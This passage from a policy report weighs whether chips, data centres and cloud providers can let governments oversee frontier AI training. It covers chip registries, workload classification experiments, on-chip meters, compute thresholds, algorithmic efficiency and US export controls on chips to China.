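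| Cloud or app distribution | No, a developer can use its own servers and website | Yes, a few companies dominate | Partly, because an app store sees the app but not the model behind it | Yes, by closing an account | Yes, by traffic or downloads |

Chips are the best candidate, with the training run and the developer company not far behind. Sastry and colleagues reached a similar result when they rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute scored "high" on all four criteria, while data, algorithms and talent scored "high" on none. Trained models scored "high" only on concentration. Sastry and colleagues were arguing for governing compute, so their ratings are not independent confirmation, but their reasons are easy to check.

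Inspecting AI at the point of distribution can miss some systems, even though a few cloud and app store companies can cut off many products. A developer with its own data centres doesn't need a cloud company to reach customers, and a model that only its developer's staff use never goes through an app store. Cloud companies are more useful to an overseer when they rent out chips for training, because they can then learn of a project before the model exists.

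### Three different claims

People who deny that AI has a bottleneck may mean any of the following:

- No bottleneck catches every AI project, large or small.
- No bottleneck catches the projects that train frontier models.
- No bottleneck lets an overseer bind foreign governments.

Koonin's evidence strongly supports the claim about every AI project. Published methods and rented chips are enough to build many useful models, and some small models are dangerous. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who ran a drug-discovery model on their own server to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector who visited only large data centres would have missed this work.

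For such models, the best bottleneck may lie outside AI. Guha and colleagues suggest that if open models are likely to multiply faster than the laboratories that can make pathogens or the suppliers of the raw materials, regulators may do better to watch those laboratories and suppliers.

There is much weaker evidence that frontier AI development lacks a step everyone must pass through, because Koonin's examples of what anyone can do with a cloud account concern smaller models. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only tens of organisations were developing AI at the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because so few firms are involved, government can keep track of frontier development without massively expanding its capacity.

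*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify many international agreements on AI. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Governments have yet to try these systems, so the forecast doesn't prove that inspection would work, but it counts against Koonin's statement that there is "no facility to inspect at the international level." Frontier developers have facilities, and the harder problem is working out what the computers inside are doing.

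Koonin is right that an American supervisor has no authority over a developer in another country. But the same is true of nuclear power, where international inspectors depend on each government's consent. Inspectors can use a bottleneck to work out where to go, but they still need permission to enter. Koonin argues separately that self-interest will stop governments from granting it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also expresses doubt about arms control for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and AI is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. Neither argument shows that a rival's largest data centres would be impossible to detect.

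Koonin's own proposals rely on the developer company as a bottleneck within the United States. He proposes letting a government body examine developers' records in confidence. He also sees merit in continuous contact between examiners and companies, and in a power to require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He prefers this approach to approval before release, and insists that it would not constrain development abroad. He warns that documentation rules can decay into "compliance theater", in which a company produces the required paperwork without becoming any safer.

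## Could inspectors use chips and data centres as the bottleneck?

A few factories make nearly all the chips that train frontier models, and the largest data centres that house them now draw as much electricity as a big city. Inspectors can therefore look at the supply chain, the buildings or both. Neither shows what the computing is for, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that inspectors could find this out more easily than Koonin believes.

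### A few companies supply the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but pays other companies to manufacture them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts only three companies that could make the most advanced processors as of 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips finer than 14 nanometres, an industry label for a generation of chips from the mid-2010s. These factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

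AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a lead of roughly 200 to one in total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch's figures for 2028 imply that Nvidia's lead in computing power will narrow to about 100 to one.

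Inspectors could count new AI chips more completely at the factories than at Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which a count of Nvidia's sales would miss, but they depend on the same few manufacturers as Nvidia. But a factory count would reveal little about who is using a chip two years later, after its owner has resold it or rented it out.

### What outsiders can see of a data centre

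The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company, could draw 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

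These are estimates, because companies rarely publish exact figures. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle may not be ahead of Colossus 2. Its researchers find possible sites through company announcements, news reports and other public sources, and study satellite images and building permits. A data centre has to get rid of its heat, so they can count the cooling units on the roof and work out roughly how much power the computers use. If they know the number and type of chips at a site, they instead multiply the number of chips by the power each one uses, which is more reliable.

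This kind of estimate has even worked for a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, partly from satellite images. But the estimate also drew on company disclosures, and nobody seems to have hidden the building. Epoch concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, and says smaller ones are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount of power.

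### How many chips does a training run need?

A simple calculation shows which projects an outsider might notice:

Chips needed = training compute ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × training time)

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed and that the training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, without interruption. Each chip then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European Union law places extra duties on a developer, needs about 3,200 chips. A run 50 times larger needs about 160,000.

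The power these chips draw depends on how efficient they are. Epoch measures data centres in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to draw 1,531 MW and provide 1.82 million H100-equivalents when complete, or about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Huawei site provides about 81,000 from its 170 MW, or 2.1 kilowatts each. The table uses these two figures as its low and high estimates. They exclude power for cooling, which typically adds another 20–40%.

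| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power of the computing equipment | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 3–7 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 27–67 MW | Possibly, if they already had a reason to look at the site |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 | 134–336 MW | Yes, but they would see only the building |

The smallest run falls between the 1,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten thought could pass for a supermarket and the 10,000 that they thought conspicuous. It is also far below the size that Epoch looks for. (Other published chip counts can differ a lot. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give about 60,000 H100s for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations at 34% of peak speed, but those assumptions work out at about 38,000.)

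The largest training run would once have stood out by itself. The biggest site that Epoch AI tracked in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and none had more than 160,000 until early 2025. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Today the same run would take up less than a tenth of Colossus 2 at its full size, and satellite images cannot show which part of the site is training a model and which part is answering customers' questions.

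A developer could also use fewer chips by training for longer. If the largest run took a year instead of 90 days, it would need about 40,000 chips and 33–83 MW, which is below Epoch's usual cut-off. A company racing its competitors would be reluctant to wait that long, but a secret government project might accept the delay. So an outsider can probably find the sites capable of a very large training run, but needs other tools to learn whether one is under way.

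### How ready are the tools?

Ansari reviews 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. He rates each one's readiness for practical use as deployable now, near-term (needing more engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. The seven tools below are the most relevant to inspection.

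| Tool | What an overseer could learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Cloud customer checks | Who is renting a large number of chips | Near-term |
| Billing records | The most computing a customer could have done | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | That a site is doing a lot of computing | Deployable now for a rough picture, near-term for identifying AI |
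| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model or doing something else | Deployable now if the customer cooperates, near-term if the customer is hiding something |
| Site visits | Whether the equipment and records match what the company declared | Deployable now |
| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research and development |

Ansari based the ratings on published papers, not trials, and chose the more cautious rating where papers disagreed. He finds that the tools most useful for an international treaty, such as on-chip metering, are generally the least ready. A national regulator could begin with the readier tools.

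### Registries and customer checks

A chip registry would give each advanced chip a number at the factory and record each sale, move and disposal. Chips can be counted one by one, like the fuel assemblies in a nuclear power station, so counting them honestly should produce no measurement error.

The registry would still have to be very accurate. The 3,200 chips in the smallest example are less than 0.2% of the number planned for Colossus 2, so a small gap in the records of one site could hide a run of 10²⁵ operations. The registry would also start without the millions of unregistered chips that companies have already bought.

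Inspectors could check part of the registry from a distance. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 300 km away. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip look further away but can't make it look closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years. He considers the software version near-term.

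Customer checks by cloud companies would cover developers who rent their chips. Banks have to find out who their customers are, and Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies do the same for anyone who wants enough chips to train a frontier model. Cloud companies already collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they log in from, but a customer can fake much of this. Since very few customers need tens of thousands of chips, the cloud company could investigate each one more thoroughly. For high-risk customers, banks sometimes trace the person who ultimately owns a company or commission an intelligence report.

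The American government began to move in this direction with Executive Order 14110, which directed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to American customers at the frontier, since a dangerous project could just as well be domestic.

A customer could rent from several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole project. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid having it reported. The customer could also train a model with one company for a month, then move the partly trained weights to another. To catch this, cloud companies would need to track both how fast a customer is computing and the running total, and somebody would need to combine their records. Ansari considers that coordination the difficult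 part of customer checks, because checking identity is simple.

Registries and customer checks can also do harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute can threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing. A threshold of tens of thousands of chips would exempt nearly every university and ordinary business.

### Bills and electricity meters

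A cloud company has to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. An overseer can use the same records to calculate the most computation a customer could have used for training. Suppose a company rents 32,000 chips for 90 days. If every chip ran at its peak speed the whole time, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company can't have used more than that to train a model on them. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it could have trained one model using 10²⁶ operations. But the overseer couldn't tell from the bill whether the company had trained one such model, ten smaller ones, or none.

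Bills are therefore better evidence that a customer followed the rules than that it broke them. They are also hard to falsify, because the customer doesn't write them. Heim and colleagues consider this kind of record-keeping highly feasible, and cloud companies would need to collect almost nothing new.

This approach works less well for some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, which own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips, but the overseer would then no longer have records kept by a separate business. An electricity supplier's meter readings can partly fill this gap, since a large site usually buys its power from another company.

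Electricity bills are a rough guide, though. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be too little for a power company to notice. A frontier training run is big enough to notice, but inspectors can't distinguish it from climate simulation or financial modelling by its electricity use alone. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often someone relying only on power use would mistake other work for AI training.

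### Can anyone tell a training run from a weather forecast?

Workload classification uses signals such as a chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic to work out what kind of job the chip is running, without reading the customer's code or data. If it works, inspectors could distinguish a rented training run from weather forecasting, which Koonin says nobody can do.

Papers on AI policy often cite an accuracy of 95%. The figure comes from an experiment in telling neural networks apart, though Ansari describes it as the accuracy of identifying AI training. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, took records of 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They summarised each chip's readings over the course of a job and trained standard statistical programs to name the neural network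 that had produced them. The best programs were right more than 95% of the time.

However, all of those jobs were AI. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) explains that the researchers ran and labelled common neural networks themselves, covering ten models in 26 variants. The experiment showed that a chip's readings reveal a lot about the job, but it included no non-AI work, such as weather forecasting, and nobody tried to disguise a job. Heim and colleagues add that real customers' work is more varied than the researchers' own, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to the regulator.

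Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's sensor readings can reveal that it is training a model, the question that matters for Koonin's claim. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings a second from the chips' built-in sensors. The jobs included training models, running finished ones, and work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier correctly identified whether a job was training a model in 98.2% of cases.

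Training is recognisable because it repeats a cycle that affects how much power and memory the chip uses. In each cycle, the chip calculates answers, then works out how to correct the model, which takes about twice as many operations, and then updates the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. They then tested it on types of disguise it had not seen before. Average accuracy was about 92%, but on the hardest cases it ranged from 43% to 87%. These classifiers have now been tested against deliberate evasion, though they still do badly against a few disguises.

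Even a good classifier can produce many false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are training. At the error rates in the study, the classifier would catch nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 30 jobs that aren't training. The company can reduce this problem by first using its billing records to rule out every customer with too few chips to matter. It would then ask the remaining customers to declare what they are doing and use the classifier to check their answers.

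A cloud customer can't easily tamper with the built-in sensors, but a company that owns the chips controls the software that reads the sensors and could send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five seconds of measurements, they could tell training, running a model and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that weren't used to train their classifier.

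The experiment also tested four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The improved classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect weight updates raised the last figure to at least 98%. An inspector could own and install such a probe, but would need access to the building, and the probe would probably need continuous supervision. The experiment used a single chip, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a hall with thousands of different machines.

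Koonin's claim is right for an observer outside the data centre, since a satellite image shows the same roof whether the computers inside are forecasting rain or training a chatbot. It looks wrong for a cloud company or an inspector who can take measurements inside. The evidence for this is limited, because Rahman and Tajdari tested other kinds of scientific computing, not a real weather model, and their largest jobs used eight chips. But a frontier training run also has features a forecast is unlikely to share, such as tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

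### Visiting the site

An inspector on site can count the chips, compare their numbers with a registry, see how they are connected and ask for the operating logs. Ansari rates visits as deployable now because they need no new technology. But visits need many trained people, and they show what a site is like only on the day of the visit.

Random sampling would make the work manageable, as it does for nuclear inspectors checking drums of plutonium, because inspectors would need to test only a small share of the chips. Suppose the owner of a site with 160,000 chips has secretly put 32,000 of them, or 20%, to work on an undeclared run. Inspectors who put reliable probes on 14 randomly chosen chips would have about a 96% chance of including at least one from that run. If the hidden run used only 3,200 chips, they would need to test about 150 for a similar chance.

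The calculation assumes the run continues during the visit. Plutonium stolen from a drum is still missing when inspectors arrive, but a developer can pause a run when they reach the gate and resume it when they leave. Surprise visits help, but a reliable record of what the chips did between visits would help more.

An inspector also can't learn much about a model by watching the chips. Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud company can probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size, but can't yet check which data the developer used, or whether the developer ran a promised safety test, without seeing confidential code or data. A sealed area inside the chip could possibly solve this by signing a statement about the program it ran. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that the current version can't cover a job spread over many chips, as every frontier run is.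 He thinks using it for this purpose needs more research and development.

### Meters inside the chip

A meter on each chip could count its operations between inspections, much as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours, and give inspectors a record they lack. Someone would still have to add up the readings from chips that worked together, because the legal thresholds apply to a whole training run.

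Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would use counters that already exist on chips such as the H100. But engineers built these counters to debug programs, and a chip's owner can access them through its control software, so they offer little protection against cheating.

Another design would scatter thousands of security circuits across the chip. Each would count down an allowance and shut off its part of the chip unless it received a new licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits would have room for proper protection against physical attack.

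The remaining design would put a separate guard processor and the AI chip inside a sealed case, and let the guard check everything that goes in or out. A single case is easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but if someone breaks into it, the whole system fails. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guard would slow the chip down.

Some campaigners want meters that can also stop a run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" that includes tamper-proof limits on how many operations a chip may perform. They acknowledge that the mechanisms requiring new hardware are not ready.

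Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, most developers would have plenty of chips without a meter.

Any meter could be broken, but Ansari argues that meters don't have to be unbreakable, so long as tampering costs companies more than compliance and leaves marks that an inspector can find. A government with a specialist laboratory could probably alter a single chip easily, but would struggle to alter 32,000 one by one. He worries more that a government might corrupt the design or the factory, because every chip from that production line would then carry the same hidden flaw.

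### Compute thresholds in law

Two governments have written compute thresholds into rules for developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models. The European Commission can update the threshold without a new law, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so.

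The American threshold, in the now-revoked Executive Order 14110, was ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The order separately required owners to report the location of any cluster that had a fast enough internal network and was capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. These reports might have helped the government check what developers told it.

The two American reporting rules left a gap. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, a cluster needed 100,000 chips before its owner had to report it. Yet 32,000 such chips can train a model of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A developer with a cluster of that size could have trained the model without reporting it, and the cluster would not have been on the government's list either.

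The European and American thresholds both depend on figures that developers report. Ansari found no independent technical way to check those figures in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. Even an honest developer must decide whether to include the computing it used on abandoned attempts, for example, and a dishonest one can report a lower figure.

An overseer could check some of these reports with tools that already exist. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it trained its new model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Its cloud bill shows that it rented 32,000 chips for the previous 90 days, enough for more than ten times as many operations. The overseer would then have good reason to ask what the chips were doing. They may have spent most of that time serving customers, so the bill doesn't prove that the developer lied. The cloud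 company may have readings from the chips that help to show how they were used.

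## Will the compute bottleneck last?

Chips and data centres can be a bottleneck only while dangerous models need a lot of them. Supporters of governing AI through compute have long expected that need to fall. The introduction to a 2023 podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, estimated that it would take a decade or two before a home computer could do training that required a specialised supercomputer in 2023.

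### Better algorithms

One training method is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose training a model to have some capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, it will take a third as many operations after one year and a 27th as many after three, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. If they become six times as efficient every year, it will take a 216th as many after three years, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

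The table extends the example to other rates. The chip counts are for a 90-day run on H100s at 40% of peak speed, so faster chips would lower them further.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed after three years | Time until the cost falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | Never |
| 2.7 times | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 8,200 | 4 years |
| 3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 3.6 years |
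| 6 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 740 | 2.2 years |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²¹ | 1 or 2 | 1 year |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated a gain of about six times a year, with a range of 1 (no gain) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times, based on a 2024 study. The 2.7 in the table comes from an estimate, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

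A more direct method is to find a newer model that matches an older one and compare their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper had few models to compare and calls the method quite unreliable.

This progress may also not happen at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to developers replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, progress over the next three years depends heavily on whether somebody finds another improvement as large as the transformer.

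The same study found that the gains were much greater for large training runs. An earlier estimate put the improvement over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for a run of 10¹⁶ operations it may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. This supports the view that better algorithms mostly help developers who already have large clusters. But one H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in under a minute, so the result is weak evidence of how much a project with several hundred chips would gain.

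### More computing at the time of use

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when it is used. Existing compute thresholds count only training, so they would treat two models with the same capability very differently.

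The following figures are illustrative, not measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed for each answer to a tenth by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer could train with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute and use about ten times as much for each answer.

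The extra computing still needs chips, so widespread use remains visible. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 2,000 tokens, which takes one H100 less than a second. If the model used a hundred times as much computing, the answer would take that chip 70 seconds. A company that sold a million such answers a day would need about 800 chips, but one person who wanted a few dangerous answers would need very little hardware.

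Ansari therefore asks how an overseer could govern AI when people use it. He reviews 20 methods for monitoring use, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules, and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. They work against users with modest skills if the company running the model cooperates, but Ansari considers none of them adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Anyone who can train the model further can also remove its built-in safeguards, although controls that a platform applies from outside may survive.

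These ratings depend largely on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

Overseeing use would also be more intrusive than overseeing training, because a company has to examine what people ask its model in order to find dangerous requests. A popular model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. The company also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

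### Training at many sites

The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together with very fast connections. But engineers have found ways to train a model on distant groups of chips that exchange results less often. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/8,000 of the 5 × 10²⁶ in the example. The run is now two years old, so its size is a minimum for what such methods can do.

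When a developer spreads a training run over many sites, each building reveals less about the run. Ansari notes that software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when several cloud companies each host part of it. But the developer still needs at least as many chips in total as it would at a single site, so spreading the run would weaken a count of chip sales less than a search for large buildings. Regulators can also count connected sites together, as the United States began to do in November 2026.

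### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute, because the teacher's developer has already done the compute-intensive training.

Nobody has a good figure for how much distillation alone saves. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Distillation is one reason prices have fallen so much faster than algorithms have improved, but cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions also contribute.

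A distilled model needs a teacher, so somebody must first have trained a model with the relevant ability. An inspector at the largest clusters could still examine that teacher before anyone distilled it, but might never find out about the distilled models. Distillation therefore weakens a plan to keep an ability out of circulation more than a plan to get early warning of it.

### Open-weight models and the time that control buys

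In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, an overseer who persuades a company to restrict a dangerous closed model has about four months before anyone can download something similar.

Better algorithms alone can't explain such a short delay. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer four months behind would still need about 69% of the leader's training compute, or about 55% if efficiency grows sixfold. The open-weight developers must therefore have had a lot of compute, learned from other companies' models or improved their algorithms unusually quickly. The leaders may also have used only part of their compute for the models they released. If compute is the main explanation, the open-weight developers also depend on large clusters, and an overseer with access to those clusters could examine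 their models before release.

Four months can be useful if a model is very good at finding flaws in software, because its developer could spend the time helping companies fix the most serious ones. But four months is much too short for slower defences, such as the American rules on screening DNA orders, which take about 11 months from announcement to full effect. The overseer would gain more time by examining a model while only its developer's staff were using it.

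Epoch's figure describes general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. The size of the original training run also matters less once a capable model's weights are public, because others can start from those weights.

### New chip makers

Chip registries and meters inside chips work best while a few cooperative companies supply nearly everyone. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead over Huawei will halve between 2026 and 2028, to about 100 to one. If it kept halving every two years, it would still be about 25 to one in 2032 and 12 to one in 2034, the earliest period in which meters inside chips could become widespread. However, two estimates are a weak basis for a trend, and a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking could change it quickly.

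A rival manufacturer can supply one training run without matching Nvidia. At 40% of peak speed, the 81,000 H100-equivalents in Huawei's Inner Mongolia data centre could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than the American notification threshold of 2023. This assumes that Huawei's chips work together as efficiently as Nvidia's, which they may not. Nvidia's lead still limits how many such runs China can carry out and how many people can use the resulting models.

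Ansari worries that the features most useful for checking a treaty, such as meters, could take about as long to develop and spread as chip manufacturing stays concentrated.

### The American export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to protect its national security and its lead in AI. These controls are the only real trial of compute as a bottleneck, but they test whether a government can withhold chips rather than whether inspectors can monitor them. They give nobody a right to inspect Chinese developers.

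The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls under a 2018 law on goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls cover chips above certain performance levels, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going.

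The policy has not been consistent. In January 2026 the government relaxed it for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence to export these chips to China, but would now decide each case separately. The conditions include:

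- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of the number shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must check the chips' capabilities, though it can test a sample from each batch.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

American prosecutors say some chips also reached China illegally. In December 2025 the Justice Department accused two Chinese men of helping to smuggle H100 and H200 chips using relabelled hardware and false paperwork. Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips* reports that, according to officials, the wider operation had tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be roughly 5,300 chips, enough for a 90-day training run of more than 10²⁵ operations.

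A much larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that operates data centres in Southeast Asia. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to China's Alibaba. The purchase figure comes from a Bloomberg review of trade records. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

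The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But the department did not restrict Megaspeed's purchases until November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted to act months earlier. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). So the government suspected Megaspeed before it restricted the company's purchases, and much of the delay was political.

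Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. DePue made it in a social media post, so it is weaker evidence than a court case or an official finding.

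The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to remote access on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or another restricted country. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres in those five countries are exempt from that requirement if the supplier files monthly reports.

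The limit on remote access is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below the compute used for today's frontier models, but the capability in the earlier example would need only that much after three years of sixfold gains. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capability, and the lower limits would affect many more ordinary customers.

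The new rule gives data centres some of the duties that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before sending the chips. After delivery, a data centre needs permission if it starts to provide restricted access. Data centres that already provided such access have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

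It is too early to know whether this will work. Officials have not explained how they will judge applications, or what will happen to a data centre that applies for a licence but doesn't get one in time. The rule also formally ended a Biden-era framework that would have controlled exports of some model weights, though the government had never enforced it. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which could give investigators an independent record to compare with exporters' reports.

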